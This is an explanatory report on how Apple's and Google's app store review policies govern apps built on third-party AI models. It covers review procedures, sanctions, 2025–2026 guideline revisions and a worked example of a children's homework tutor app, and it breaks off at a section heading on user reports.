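# App store review as private governance of AI apps

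## What is app store review, and in what sense does it govern AI?

In app store review, a software marketplace examines an app before listing it, and afterwards examines the app's updates and any complaints about it. The best-known marketplaces for phone apps are Google Play and Apple's App Store, which opened in 2008. Apple's store held 2,172,472 apps and drew about 893 million visitors a week in 2025, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Both companies publish rules for apps, apply them using software and human reviewers, and expel developers who break them.

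Many apps, called wrapper apps, now get their main function from a foundation model that their developers did not build. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A different company, the model provider, runs the model and sells access to it over the internet. App store review covers the wrapper, which is only one part of what the user interacts with.

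### How a request travels

Suppose a user asks a letter-writing app to draft a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, and attaches a photo of the tenancy agreement. The app sends the text and photo to the developer's server. That server typically adds instructions about what tone to take and which subjects to refuse, attaches a key that identifies the developer as a paying customer, and forwards everything to the model provider. The model's draft returns by the same route. Some developers skip the server and have the app call the provider directly. The app store doesn't handle the traffic in either case.

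Separate contracts govern the relationships among the user, the developer, the store and the model provider. The user accepts the developer's terms and privacy policy and, separately, the store's terms for accounts and purchases. The developer accepts the store's developer agreement, which is the Apple Developer Program License Agreement for Apple and the Developer Distribution Agreement for Google. The developer also buys model access under the provider's terms of use. The store and the provider ordinarily have no contract with each other about the app.

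Apple therefore reaches the model provider only through the developer. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (6 February 2026 edition) require a developer who uses a third-party service to make sure that the service's terms permit it (guideline 5.2.2), and to disclose any sharing of personal data with "third-party AI" and get the user's permission first (5.1.2(i)). The developer is also responsible for everything in the app, including other companies' code. Apple has revised the guidelines twice since, on 8 June and 16 October. A line-by-line comparison by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, shows no June change to these passages. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) describes three October changes, none of them to these passages.

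The store can refuse to list the app, hold back an update, hide the app from search, remove it, or close the developer's account, but it cannot stop or correct an individual answer. It influences what the model tells the tenant only indirectly, through the developer's need to stay in the store.

### From submission to sanction

A developer submits an app to Apple with a description, screenshots, answers to questions about its age rating, and notes for the reviewer. Apple asks for a working demo account and live back-end services so the reviewer can use the app much as a customer would. Software scans the app for malware. Apple reports in *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) that AI tools also look for malicious patterns, measure an app's similarity to others, and flag suspicious changes in updates, which helps human reviewers decide where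 to focus. Apple says experts review every app.

Apple says in *App Review*, its guide for developers, that on average 90% of submissions get a decision within 24 hours, compared with the 73% reported by MacRumors (2021). In 2025, Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions, or roughly 25,000 a day, and rejected 2,093,244 of them, about 23%.

Most of those rejections were for apps that did not work properly, not for dangerous ones. About 1.35 million cited the "Performance" section of the guidelines, which covers crashes, unfinished apps and misleading descriptions, among other things. Only 151,159, about 7% of all rejected submissions, cited the "Safety" section. That percentage understates Apple's attention to harm, because the privacy rules are in the "Legal" section and the ban on hidden features is in "Performance".

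After a rejection, Apple tells the developer which guideline the app broke. The developer can reply, fix the problem and resubmit. A developer who thinks the reviewer misunderstood the app or acted unfairly can also appeal to Apple's App Review Board, once per rejected submission. In 2025, Apple approved 387,087 submissions after developers responded in these ways. Apple reviews updates too, but it will not delay a bug fix for an app already in the store over a guideline violation unless the violation raises a legal or safety issue.

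Approval is provisional. Users, researchers and rival developers can report an app at any time, and Apple removes apps that change after review. In 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 apps for bait-and-switch, in which a developer shows reviewers a harmless app, such as a calculator, and gives users something else after approval.

Google's procedure is similar, with a somewhat larger stated role for machines. As Google's *Enforcement Process* explains, automated models remove some violating content by themselves and pass cases that need more context to trained analysts, whose decisions then serve as training data for the models. Google also takes into account the developer's past violations and any third-party code in the app. In 2025 Google kept more than 1.75 million apps off Google Play and banned over 80,000 developer accounts. Its sanctions form a longer ladder than Apple's:

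| Sanction on Google Play | Effect on the app | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | The new app or update does not appear; an earlier approved version stays available | No effect on the account's standing |
| Limited visibility or regions | The app is harder to find, or available only in certain regions | No effect on the account's standing |
| Removal | All versions leave the store until the developer submits a compliant one | Several removals may lead to a suspension |
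| Suspension | All versions leave the store, and the developer cannot reuse the package | A strike against the account |
| Restricted account | All of the developer's apps leave the store | No publishing until the developer has fixed every violation |
| Termination | All of the developer's apps leave the store | Related accounts close too, and Google terminates any new one |

Apple enforces its rules mainly through rejection, removal and termination. Its June 2026 revision added an intermediate step for apps with user-generated content (material that users create or post). Apple now asks the developer to take down offending content and submit a plan for improvement, and it may remove the app until the improvement is visible. It can still immediately remove the app and expel the developer for egregious or repeated violations.

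Developers have most reason to fear termination, because they lose all their apps over a fault in one. *Pending Termination Notice*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes a notice accusing the poster's account of repeatedly submitting apps with unresolved violations to evade review. The developer denied any such intention, appealed on 4 June 2026 and offered to withdraw the app in question. The post gives only the developer's side, but it illustrates how a series of ordinary rejections can threaten a whole business.

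Apple imposes these heavier sanctions mostly for fraud. In 2025 it terminated 193,035 developer accounts, all but 333 of them for fraud. It also removed 166,899 apps, about 98% of them either for fraud (90,608) or in a clean-up of outdated apps (72,271). Apple cited its rule on sexual and pornographic content for 360 removals and its rule on user-generated content for 241. The fraud figure may well include apps that were harmful in other ways, but Apple's large published totals reveal very little about how it treats the harms that people associate with generative AI.

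### Private governance and gatekeepers

Private governance means rules that a company or association, not a state, makes and enforces, and that others must in practice obey. A related idea from legal scholarship is the gatekeeper, a party that can prevent a wrong by refusing a service the wrongdoer needs. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold gatekeepers liable for misconduct they could prevent but neither commit nor chiefly profit from. Kraakman's examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. An app store fits the description reasonably well, because it does not write the harmful app but the app's developer cannot easily reach phone users without the store.

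A later account, Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* (2020), fits app stores even more closely. It describes large firms that police other businesses through contracts, reserving a right to inspect them and pressuring or punishing those that break the rules. A store's developer agreement gives the store similar powers. But Van Loo is mainly concerned with firms that do this work on behalf of regulators, whereas Apple and Google wrote most of their app rules on their own initiative. Van Loo's warning that a badly designed system creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority" applies at least as strongly to a firm that no regulator appointed.

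Scholars first examined the stores' governing role at length in work on privacy. Van Hoboken and Ó Fathaigh, in *Smartphone platforms as privacy regulators* (2021), argued that platform policies can determine whether users' privacy is protected, and asked what role platforms should have in protecting it. Krämer, in *The death of privacy policies* (2024), examined the privacy labels that both stores require developers to fill in, and whether those labels satisfy EU data protection law. Their compliance matters because a developer may fill in the store's form and assume that the law requires nothing more.

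Three features support the view that app stores govern, rather than merely set terms of business as any shop does. The stores have general written rules, they enforce those rules with sanctions that can end a business, and developers cannot easily leave.

The rules are partly open-ended. Apple reserves the right to reject whatever it finds "over the line", says, borrowing a judge's phrase, that it will know the line when it sees it, and warns that a new kind of app may prompt a new rule at any time. Enforcement is also patchy. Kesler, Skiera and colleagues (2024) checked whether 852 apps on Apple's and Google's platforms accurately disclosed sending device identifiers to advertisers, and found that about 40% did not comply. That was a narrow rule about observable data traffic, which ought to be easier to police than a language model's output.

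A developer can always avoid app store review by offering the same AI service as a website, and Apple's guidelines recommend the open web to anyone who dislikes its terms. Android phones also accept apps from outside the Google Play store. Apple permits other marketplaces in some countries, but it still requires iPhone apps distributed there to pass notarization, a shorter review under only some of its guidelines. Leaving an app store is therefore possible but puts developers at a disadvantage, and those who leave Apple's store rarely avoid Apple's control of the iPhone entirely.

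Apple and Google largely do not give public reasons for their decisions, as people expect public regulators to do. They explain a rejection or removal privately to the developer and publish yearly totals. Outsiders usually learn why a particular app disappeared only if the developer or a journalist makes the reason public, so they cannot readily check whether the stores treat similar cases alike.

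The other is independent appeal. Developers normally have to appeal to the company that made the decision, through Apple's App Review Board or the single appeal that Google allows against each enforcement action. Apple received 26,305 appeals against app removals in 2025 and restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. Apple says this is because most of the apps in these appeals were illegal or fraudulent, which may be true but can't be checked from the published figures.

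EU law has improved matters somewhat by requiring platforms to run a formal complaints system for business users and report on it, though Apple also handles these complaints itself. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* records 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, and Apple upheld its original decision in 43 of them. Courts and regulators are a more independent and sometimes powerful check. MacRumors' archive of *App Store Review Guidelines* coverage includes rule changes that followed a European Commission order in 2024 and a US court ruling in Epic Games' case against Apple in 2025. But both concerned payments and links to outside offers, and litigation on that scale is of little use to a small developer with one rejected app.

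The stores therefore govern AI in a limited sense. They set conditions that developers must meet to offer a model through a phone app. They do not control how a provider trains the model, or what the model does on the web or inside a company's own systems.

### Have policymakers noticed?

The British government has built a policy instrument around this role. Its *Code of practice for app store operators and app developers (updated)* (2023) asks store operators to vet apps before approval, publish an overview of their security checks, and take down a clearly malicious app within 48 hours of verifying the problem. The government also asks them to give developers reasons they can act on and seven days to challenge such a removal. Because operators set the policies for their stores, it expects them to take reasonable steps to verify that developers follow the code. The provisions on reasons and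 appeals address the weaknesses described above, although the appeal may still be internal and the reasons need not be public.

The code, however, treats the stores as guardians of security and privacy, not as regulators of AI. It defines malicious apps as those that illegally take data, money or control of a device, or that involve other illegal activity. A wrapper app that confidently gave wrong medical advice could satisfy all eight of the code's principles. The code also exempts companies that supply programming interfaces to other businesses, because it holds developers responsible for understanding the services they use. That exemption seems to cover model providers that sell access to developers. Here the government and Apple both place responsibility on developers.

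The code is also not binding. The UK government intended to review adherence after June 2024 and then advise ministers on next steps. The latest addition to its document collection *App security and privacy* (2022) is a set of research reports from December 2024.

### Three explanations of the stores' conduct

Companies that run app stores review apps even though, for the most part, no law requires them to. A review of Van Loo's article in Jotwell, an online journal that discusses recent legal scholarship, lists several reasons why private firms police others. Banks watch their borrowers to protect their own collateral, stock exchanges discipline members to protect the industry's reputation, and legislatures make some firms liable for what others do. Adapted to app stores, these reasons suggest three explanations for why the companies review apps.

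The first explanation, Apple's own, is that review prevents harm. When Australia's competition regulator looked into claims that Apple used review to entrench its dominance, the company replied that it aimed to protect consumers from "fraudulent, non-functioning, malicious or scam apps". If this is the main motive, we would expect the strictest rules to cover the gravest harms and to apply equally to developers of every size. We would also expect reviewers to test what an AI app produces, both before and after approval, and enforcement to follow promptly on evidence of harm, with or without press coverage.

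The second explanation is that review moves responsibility onto developers. The store writes rules so that, when something goes wrong, the developer has already promised that it would not. If so, the rules would consist largely of duties to disclose, obtain consent, moderate and remove. Reviewers would check that the required privacy policy, consent screen or report button exists, and focus less on whether it works. The store would tend to act after a complaint, a critical report or a letter from a regulator, and it would penalize the developer without admitting that review had failed.

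The third explanation is that review protects the store owner's business. Apple and Google earn commissions on sales made through apps, and both offer software that competes with apps in their stores. Google also provides AI models. If this explanation is right, the strictest rules should cover payments, rival storefronts and apps that could replace a function of the phone. Scrutiny should increase when such a threat appears and relax for partners whose departure would hurt the store. The store owner need not be acting in bad faith. *When Serving the Public Interest Generates Private Gains*, a study of Apple's 2021 privacy policy, argues that the same act can protect a platform's users and make the businesses on the other side of the market more dependent on the platform. *Do App Stores Impact Competition by Entering Their Own Markets?* provides evidence against cruder versions of the business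 explanation. It reports that downloads of other developers' apps rose when Apple launched its own, and finds no substantial harm to competition in either store. However, that study covers the launch of rival apps, not decisions about which apps to reject.

A single rule will often fit more than one of these explanations. Apple's revision of 16 October 2026 names nonconsensual intimate imagery (sexual or nude images of a real person, real or generated, made or shared without consent) as a problem that apps must guard against, which suits the first explanation. It also makes developers responsible for removing such content, which suits the second. The timing favours the second as well. According to *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026), the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, had reported dozens of AI "nudify" apps in the store in January and published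 a further investigation in April. Apple says its rules had always prohibited these apps. If so, the delay was in enforcing them. It should be easier to separate the three explanations in cases where two apps pose a similar danger but only one threatens the store owner's revenue or belongs to a company the store badly needs to keep.

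## What do Apple's rules ask of an app built on another company's model?

Apple has no separate rulebook for AI apps. In its guidelines dated 6 February 2026, Apple mentions AI in one sentence, about sharing personal data, and chatbots in one guideline, about software that runs outside the app. The June revision added nothing on AI, and the October one extends the rules on user-generated content to "AI content creation apps". Otherwise, an app built on another company's model has to follow the rules Apple wrote for all apps.

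To see how those rules work in practice, suppose a small company sells a homework tutor app for pupils aged 11 to 15. When a pupil types a question or photographs a worksheet, the company's server forwards it to a model provider for an explanation. The company's only control over the model is through its instructions, which tell the model to explain the method and not just give the answer.

### Sending pupils' questions to the model

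Since November 2025, Apple's rule on third-party AI (5.1.2(i)) has required developers to "clearly disclose where personal data will be shared". The tutoring company must tell its users that an outside AI company will receive their questions, and get their explicit permission before sending the first one. This applies even if the questions go through the tutoring company's own server, because the AI company still receives them.

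Apple does not prescribe the form of the notice. The word "where" suggests that the company should name the provider, and a line deep in a privacy policy would hardly count as explicit permission. Apple's guidelines also don't define "personal data" or "third-party AI". A typed equation on its own is probably not personal data, but a photographed worksheet with the pupil's name at the top is. The company can't know which of these a pupil will send, so it is safest to ask everyone for permission.

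The privacy policy has to cover the provider too. Under 5.1.1(i), the company must list the data it collects and all the ways it uses them, explain how long it keeps them, and confirm that any third party receiving them will give "the same or equal protection". This is hard for a small developer to promise, because it knows how the provider stores prompts mainly from the provider's own terms and usually can't inspect the provider's systems. If the provider keeps prompts for longer than the tutor's policy allows, the company has broken its promise even though its app hasn't changed. The company also needs further consent before anyone reuses the questions for a new purpose, such as training a model, unless the law explicitly allows it (5.1.2(ii)). Apple can punish only the company for a breach, which fits the explanation that review moves responsibility onto developers.

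Some of the older privacy rules fit wrapper apps poorly. Apple bars developers from making paid features depend on access to user data (5.1.1(ii)), and it allows them to share data with third parties only "to improve the app or serve advertising" (5.1.2(i)). Read literally, these rules would stop a paid tutoring app from requiring users to enter a question, or from sending that question to a model just to get an answer. Apple evidently doesn't read them that way, since its store carries many apps that do both, but the written rules don't include that permission.

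The pupils' ages are a more serious problem. Apps in the Kids Category, the store's section for children, may not send "personally identifiable information or device information to third parties" (1.3), even with the user's permission. The company would have to remove names, faces and schools from every question and photo before forwarding it, which is hard to guarantee when children can type anything. It could stay out of the Kids Category, but then it may not use phrases such as "For Kids" in its name or description (2.3.8), and it must still comply with children's privacy laws (5.1.4). Apple warns that a parental gate, a check meant to stop a child from continuing alone, is generally not the same as the parental consent those laws require.

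The guidelines set no minimum age for apps that rely on an outside model. Apple's own assistant, by contrast, is unavailable to users under 13, according to Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*.

A developer can avoid the permission step by using a model that runs on the phone, because the app then shares no data. Apple offers developers its own models through its Foundation Models framework. The November rule therefore adds a screen for users of apps that call OpenAI's or Google's servers, but not for users of apps that rely on Apple's on-device model. This benefits Apple's business, but a company concerned only with privacy might do the same, since data that stay on the phone can't leak from a provider's server, so the rule does little to show which motive Apple had.

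### The provider's terms and the app's originality

The tutoring company must also be "specifically permitted" to use the model under the provider's terms (5.2.2), so following the provider's usage policy becomes a condition of staying in the store. If the provider required age checks for services aimed at minors, a tutoring app without them would violate Apple's rules as well as the provider's. But a developer has to prove it has permission only if Apple asks, and Apple may never do so.

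Under guideline 4.1(c), an app can't use another developer's icon, brand or product name in its own icon or name without that developer's approval, so the company couldn't call its app "ChatGPT Tutor" unless OpenAI agreed. It could probably say in the description that the app uses an OpenAI model, since 4.1(c) covers only the name and icon. But Apple also warns developers not to pack descriptions and keywords with trademarks "just to game the system" (2.3.7).

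Apple also wants an app to have features and content that "elevate it beyond a repackaged website" (4.2), so a chat window that only reproduces the provider's own site risks rejection. Since June 2026 it has also told developers not to submit apps "indistinguishable from what's already widely available" (4.3(b)). This is a particular problem for wrapper apps, because any competitor can buy access to the same model. The tutor has to stand out through what the company built around the model, such as exercises matched to a syllabus or a record of the mistakes a pupil keeps making.

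The payment rules treat an AI tutor less favourably than a human one. A teacher who gives live one-to-one lessons through an app may take payment outside Apple's in-app purchase system (3.1.3(d)). A company that sells the same help from a model must generally use that system, on which Apple earns a commission (3.1.1). Exceptions include looser rules in some countries and a provision for apps sold only to organizations such as schools (3.1.3(c)). The distinction between digital goods and human services predates the current wave of AI apps, so Apple did not design it against them. Still, this is one of the few places where Apple's rules are stricter for an AI service than for a person doing similar work, and the reason is unrelated to harm to pupils.

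### What the model may show

Apple prohibits "overtly sexual or pornographic material" (1.1.4), whether a person or a model made it. The tutor's developer must keep the model from writing erotica when a fifteen-year-old asks for it, but Apple does not explain how well the safeguard has to work. The guideline does not distinguish between a model that lapses once under determined prompting and one that complies with every request, and Apple decides which deserves rejection.

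Accuracy gets much less attention. Guideline 1.1.6 prohibits "false information and features", and a label such as "for entertainment purposes" does not excuse them. The rule could in principle cover a tutoring app that teaches the wrong formula. But Apple's examples are inaccurate device data, fake location trackers and prank calls, which suggests that it had deliberate tricks in mind. If reviewers applied the rule to every false statement by a language model, they would have to reject most chatbots.

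Medical apps face a stricter rule, though it too was written with other kinds of app in mind. Apple may examine them with "greater scrutiny" if they could give inaccurate information or help to diagnose or treat patients (1.4.1). Developers must disclose the data and methods behind any claim of accuracy "relating to health measurements", and Apple will reject an app whose method it can't validate. This requirement is clearly aimed at apps that pretend to take blood pressure with a phone's camera. An app that passes symptoms to a model and returns advice doesn't measure anything, so its only firm duty under this rule is to remind users to check with a doctor. In 2026 Apple also began asking developers of health apps in Europe, the UK and the US to declare whether their app is a regulated medical device, but they can answer no.

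For the tutoring company, the most practical content rule may be the one on age ratings. Apple tells developers to answer its rating questions "honestly" so that parental controls work (2.3.6), and since November 2026 the questions have also covered virtual companions that engage in sexual or romantic content. Unlike a game developer, who can count the violent scenes in a game, the tutoring company has to predict what a general-purpose model might say to a child, so the accuracy of its rating depends on its own testing.

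Apple's moderation rule, guideline 1.2, requires an app with user-generated content to have a filter for objectionable material, a way to report it, timely responses to reports, the ability to block abusive users, and published contact details. If pupils could post the model's explanations to a class feed, the tutor would clearly fall under this rule. The safeguards are harder to interpret in a private chat, because nobody posts anything and the only user to block is the pupil. A reasonable developer would filter both questions and answers, put a report button beside each answer, and keep the ability to suspend accounts.

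### When is a model "software not embedded in the binary"?

Guideline 4.7 is the only one that mentions chatbots, and its scope is uncertain. It allows apps to offer certain software that is "not embedded in the binary" (the compiled program a developer submits for review). Apple lists mini apps and mini games written in web languages, streaming games, chatbots and plug-ins, and also allows emulators to download old games. The developer is responsible for all this software, including its compliance with the guidelines and the law.

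On a broad reading, guideline 4.7 covers every chat app that calls a remote model. That would include the tutor, because the pupil converses with a model that runs on the provider's computers and is not in the app's binary. On a narrow reading, the guideline covers only apps that host other people's chatbots, such as one that lets users choose among hundreds of characters made by other users or companies.

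The narrow reading fits the rest of the guideline better. Under 4.7.4, a developer must provide an index of the software in the app, with a link to each item, which would be pointless for a tutor with one model. Under 4.7.3, the developer needs explicit consent before sharing data with "any individual software", which implies that there are several pieces. Apps also typically host many of each of the other items on Apple's list. But Apple wrote "chatbots" without limiting the word to third-party ones, and it justifies the extra rules partly by user safety, which matters just as much when there is only one chatbot. A reviewer could therefore cite the text to defend applying 4.7 to the tutor.

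The choice between the narrow and broad readings of 4.7 mattered quite a lot before October 2026. A private chat app could argue that it had no user-generated content, and on the narrow reading it would then have needed no filter or report button. The October wording of 1.2 now requires those safeguards of AI content creation apps directly. The broad reading would still add two duties. The tutoring company would need consent "in each instance" when it shared data with the chatbot, and it would have to identify software that exceeds the app's age rating and restrict it by the user's verified or declared age (4.7.5). The company would be prudent to build the age check under either reading.

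Rule 2.5.2 separately limits what the tutor can do with a model's output. An app may not download or run code that "introduces or changes features or functionality of the app". The rule doesn't affect an explanation of fractions, which is only text. If the model wrote a small interactive quiz and the app ran it, the company would come close to breaking the rule, unless it could present the quiz as one of the mini apps that 4.7 allows. Apps that teach programming have a limited exemption, provided users can view and edit all the source code. Apple relied on 2.5.2 when it blocked apps that write other apps.

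Neither 4.7 nor 2.5.2 clearly covers changes on the server. The tutoring company can rewrite its instructions to the model, and the provider can replace the model with a newer one, without sending new code to the phone. Apple requires developers to describe new functions "with specificity" in their notes to reviewers (2.3.1(a)), but those notes accompany a submission, and these changes don't involve one.

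### Three revisions in a year

Apple made nine changes to the guidelines in November 2025, but its descriptions of them don't reliably show what was new. It called a requirement to restrict creator content by age (1.2.1(a)) a "new guideline", but said the revision "clarifies" almost the same requirement for mini apps and chatbots (4.7.5).

The sentence on third-party AI partly restates an existing rule. Apple called it a clarification and did not list the broader ban on sharing personal data without permission among the changes, so that ban must be older. Previously, a developer could plausibly have argued that a model provider was just a supplier, like the company that hosts its server, and that users' general consent covered it. That argument no longer works, because since November 2025 the developer has had to disclose the transfer to the AI company and get explicit permission for it.

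Press reports connected the new Guideline 4.1(c), on names and icons, with the many apps that imitated Sora, OpenAI's video app, after its launch in autumn 2025, though Apple named no app in its announcement. The guidelines already told developers not to copy a popular app with "minor changes" to its name or interface (4.1(a)) and not to use trademarks without permission (5.2.1). Under 4.1(c), Apple no longer needs to decide whether an app is a copy or misleads anyone, because putting someone else's product name in the title without approval is enough to break the rule. Among AI companies, this mainly benefits the large providers whose names are worth copying, but it also benefits users who would have paid for a fake Sora.

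The revision of 8 June 2026 changed more of the text, and ConductAtlas counted nine added sentences and fifteen modified ones. Four of the additions concern guideline 1.2. Apple now requires an improvement plan after it finds offending content, which is a new duty. A less noticeable addition makes developers responsible for removing content that violates "your terms of service, or your community standards", so developers who promise more in their own terms give Apple more to enforce. For example, if the tutoring company promises in its terms that the app will never write a pupil's essay, Apple can now treat a shared essay as a violation of Apple's rules.

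The June wording of 4.3(b) is broader than February's but milder in one respect. The February version told developers to avoid "saturated" categories and required newcomers to offer "a unique, high-quality experience". The June version begins with the general ban on indistinguishable apps, which can apply to any category. For the established kinds of app it lists, such as dating apps and simple timers, it asks for something "meaningfully different or improved", which is easier to achieve than uniqueness. Apple also warned for the first time in this guideline that it may later remove such apps if they "do not attract customers". Chatbots and AI tutors are not on the list, but Apple presents the list as examples, so the rule may still apply to them. Apple also added a line to the introduction telling all developers to ensure children get "age-appropriate experiences" inside their apps, without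 explaining how.

Apple announced its 16 October revision in two posts. Rijo (2026) observed in *Apple's rule 2.3.14 bans discount prices in App Store creative assets* that one post lists seven changes, the other explains only the three about safety, and neither gives an effective date or a marked-up text. Developers had to work out for themselves which words had changed.

The differences matter most in guideline 1.2. Apple's explanation says that the moderation rules "now explicitly cover" nonconsensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated imagery, as content that apps must "proactively prevent and remove". The guideline itself is less direct. According to Rijo, who compared the two texts, it lists such imagery with intellectual property infringement and anonymous bullying among the "particular challenges" these apps present. The four required safeguards are the same in substance as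 before. The word "proactively" comes from Apple's explanation, while the guideline requires a filter and makes the developer responsible for removal.

Apple's explanation gives much less prominence to the change that matters most for wrapper apps. Guideline 1.2 now begins with apps that let users "create, generate, upload, share, or otherwise contribute content", and explicitly includes AI content creation apps. In February it referred only to "user-generated content or social networking services". The developer of an app that makes a picture or an essay for one person, who never posts it, could reasonably have considered the app exempt then, but can't easily do so now. This is probably the year's largest new obligation for developers of private AI tools, though Apple's list of changes describes it as a clarification of the "app types" that the guideline covers. It remains unclear whether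 an app that answers questions counts as a content creation app, but the tutor's explanations are content that a pupil generates, so the company would be unwise to rely on an exemption.

Under the October text, developers who lack appropriate safeguards, or who don't fix violations after notice, also "may be considered in violation of the Developer Code of Conduct". That code (5.6) provides for terminating the developer's account, which may be restored if Apple approves a written plan for improvement. Under the June text, developers risked expulsion only for egregious or repeated behaviour.

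The new guideline 2.5.19 on hidden features is closer to a restatement. Apple says it clarifies a long-standing policy from 2.3.1, and the February edition already banned "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features". Apple's explanation stresses bait-and-switch. すまほん!!'s *審査後に「変身」する悪質アプリ、ついにアップルが強硬策* (2026), an article on a Japanese phone-news site, describes a somewhat different emphasis in the guideline itself, under which Apple can remove an app and act against the developer's account for trying to conceal undocumented features in the binary, for instance by obfuscating the code. The mention of obfuscation seems to be new. It is of limited use against a wrapper app, because the developer can hide a function by changing instructions on a server without obfuscating the binary. The broader requirement that an app's functions be clear to users and to App Review would still apply.

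Apple added an explicit sanction to Section 5, on legal matters. In February it warned that it would notify the authorities about apps that facilitate human trafficking or child exploitation. In October it added that it will remove these apps from its store and block them from alternative distribution. Apple says it has always removed such apps, so the main change is the written commitment to block them outside its own store.

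### Does Apple ask for tests of the model?

No rule in the February text requires a developer to evaluate a model, test its safety or submit documentation about it, and no such rule appears in the June comparison or Apple's list of October changes. The closest provisions serve other purposes. Developers must test their apps "for bugs and stability" (2.1(a)), which means checking that the tutor doesn't crash, and the validation rule for medical apps concerns measurements. ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines*, a machine-written summary of the October edition, mentions that apps needing regulatory approval are asked for documentation, but this would be a regulator's paperwork about the product, such as a medical licence.

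The tutoring company could therefore satisfy every guideline without measuring how often its explanations are wrong. It must give reviewers a working account and explain any feature that isn't obvious, but Apple doesn't require it to name the model in its notes. If Apple's main aim were to prevent harm from AI output, it would probably ask for some evidence of how the model behaves, much as it requires a drug dosage calculator to come from an approved kind of institution or have a regulator's approval (1.4.2). Apple may prefer to judge the finished app by using it, and requiring test results would burden small developers. But its written requirements concentrate on notices, permissions and moderation tools, as one would expect if the rules serve to shift responsibility.

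Some websites attribute stricter AI rules to Apple. Some report that Apple requires human review of AI output, but that rule is not in Apple's February edition or its later lists of changes. ConductAtlas has quoted Apple as requiring apps to "clearly indicate when content is AI-generated", and another of its pages attributes a further clause on AI-generated content to Apple. Neither clause is in the February edition. The site now states that it has withheld clauses it had earlier published from the document. Its comparison of the February and June editions is more dependable because the "before" sentences match Apple's own text.

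Summaries of the rules can also contain smaller errors. Open Terms Archive's *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software* describes the mini apps in guideline 4.7 as "embedded software", although the whole guideline is about software that isn't embedded. A developer who relies on summaries may build a label Apple doesn't require and miss a mandatory permission screen.

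Apple may still write more specific rules. When it opened a test version of Siri AI to all developers in autumn 2026, Apple promised further details about "the terms and usage policies" for apps that connect to it.

### Which rules apply outside Apple's store?

In its February edition, Apple named the European Union and Japan as places where developers can distribute iPhone apps outside its store, and Apple has since opened this route in Brazil. Apple marks the guidelines that still apply to such apps under notarization. In the February edition, the marks divide the rules for wrapper apps as follows:

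| Guideline | Subject | Does it apply under notarization? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.4 | Sexual and pornographic material | No |
| 1.1.6 | False information and features | Yes |
| 1.2 | User-generated content | No, except for age limits on creator content |
| 1.3 | Kids Category | No |
| 1.4.1 | Medical apps | Yes |
| 2.3.1(a) | Hidden features | Yes |
| 2.3.6 | Honest age rating | Yes |
| 2.5.2 | Downloaded code | Yes |
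| 3.1 | Payments | No |
| 4.1(c) | Other developers' names and icons | No, although the ban on impersonation in 4.1(b) does |
| 4.2 and 4.3(b) | Usefulness and originality | No |
| 4.7 | Mini apps, chatbots and other outside software | In part: consent and age limits remain, but filtering and the index do not |
| 5.1.1(i) and 5.1.2(i) | Privacy policy and third-party AI | Yes |
| 5.2.2 | Permission from the third-party service | No |

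If the tutoring company moved to another marketplace, Apple would still require it to tell pupils about the model provider, obtain permission and rate the app honestly. Apple's rules would let it drop the report button, sell an app no different from many others and ignore the provider's terms, though the provider could still cut off its access to the model. The other marketplace might also impose its own moderation rules.

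Most of the rules that lapse concern what an app shows and how it competes, while those that remain concern the user's data, the phone's security and the developer's honesty. The severity of the harm does not easily explain this division. A false age rating breaks Apple's rules everywhere, but the February edition applies neither the ban on pornography nor the moderation rules to a notarized app that makes sexual images of real adults. The division may not be entirely Apple's choice, because it opened these routes under pressure from regulators, and competition law may not give it the power to impose its own content preferences on rival stores. The October change to section 5 shows that Apple is willing to claim that power for child exploitation and human trafficking. Apple's explanation, published the same day, did not promise a similar block for nonconsensual images of adults.

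## What do Google Play and other marketplaces ask?

Google, unlike Apple, has a separate policy for apps that generate content with AI. The April 2026 text of the policy, *AI-Generated Content*, is only a few paragraphs long and sets two main duties for developers. They must prevent their apps from generating anything that Google's other policies prohibit, such as content that exploits children or helps people deceive others. They must also let users report offensive output without leaving the app.

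### Which apps does Google's policy cover?

In July 2026, Google's separate help page on the policy's scope listed chatbots in which the conversation is a central feature, apps that turn text, speech or pictures into images, and apps that generate voice or video recordings of real people. The list is open-ended, and coverage depends on what an app generates, regardless of who runs the model. The policy would cover the homework tutor described earlier, because pupils converse with a model in it.

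Google leaves out three kinds of app "at this time". One is an app that only hosts AI content, such as a social network where people post pictures they generated elsewhere. Another is an app that only summarizes documents or search results. The last is a productivity app that uses AI to improve an existing feature, such as an email app that suggests drafts.

The productivity exclusion rarely applies to wrapper apps, because it is for apps that use AI to improve an existing feature, as an email app might. A letter-writing app that does nothing without a model has no existing feature to improve, so Google's policy probably covers it. A wrapper app that only summarizes is exempt, but it would lose the exemption if it let readers ask follow-up questions. A social network would also come under the policy if it added its own image generator.

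These boundaries depend more on an app's design than on how dangerous its output is. A summarizer that omits a warning from a medicine leaflet could do more harm than a chatbot that swears, yet the policy requires a report button only for the chatbot. The productivity exclusion also benefits Google, which offers AI drafting in Gmail, but it covers rival email apps on the same terms, so it is weak evidence that Google wrote the policy to protect its own business.

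### What counts as a violation?

Google gives eight examples of violations:

- sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent
- recordings of real people that facilitate scams
- content that encourages self-harm or other dangerous behaviour
- demonstrably false or deceptive election content
- content that facilitates bullying and harassment
- apps intended mainly for sexual gratification
- official documents that enable dishonesty
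- malicious code

Nearly all of these involve someone using a model to hurt or deceive another person, or a model encouraging users to hurt themselves. The list doesn't include unintentional errors. If a health chatbot recommended the wrong dose, the developer could argue that the output was neither offensive nor deceptive. Google says the list is not exhaustive, but it gives accuracy about as little attention as Apple does.

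Google's written standard for offensive content is very strict. It makes developers responsible for ensuring that their apps don't generate any, which few developers of a general-purpose chatbot could promise. Like Apple, Google hasn't said how much failure it will tolerate.

### Where do users' reports go?

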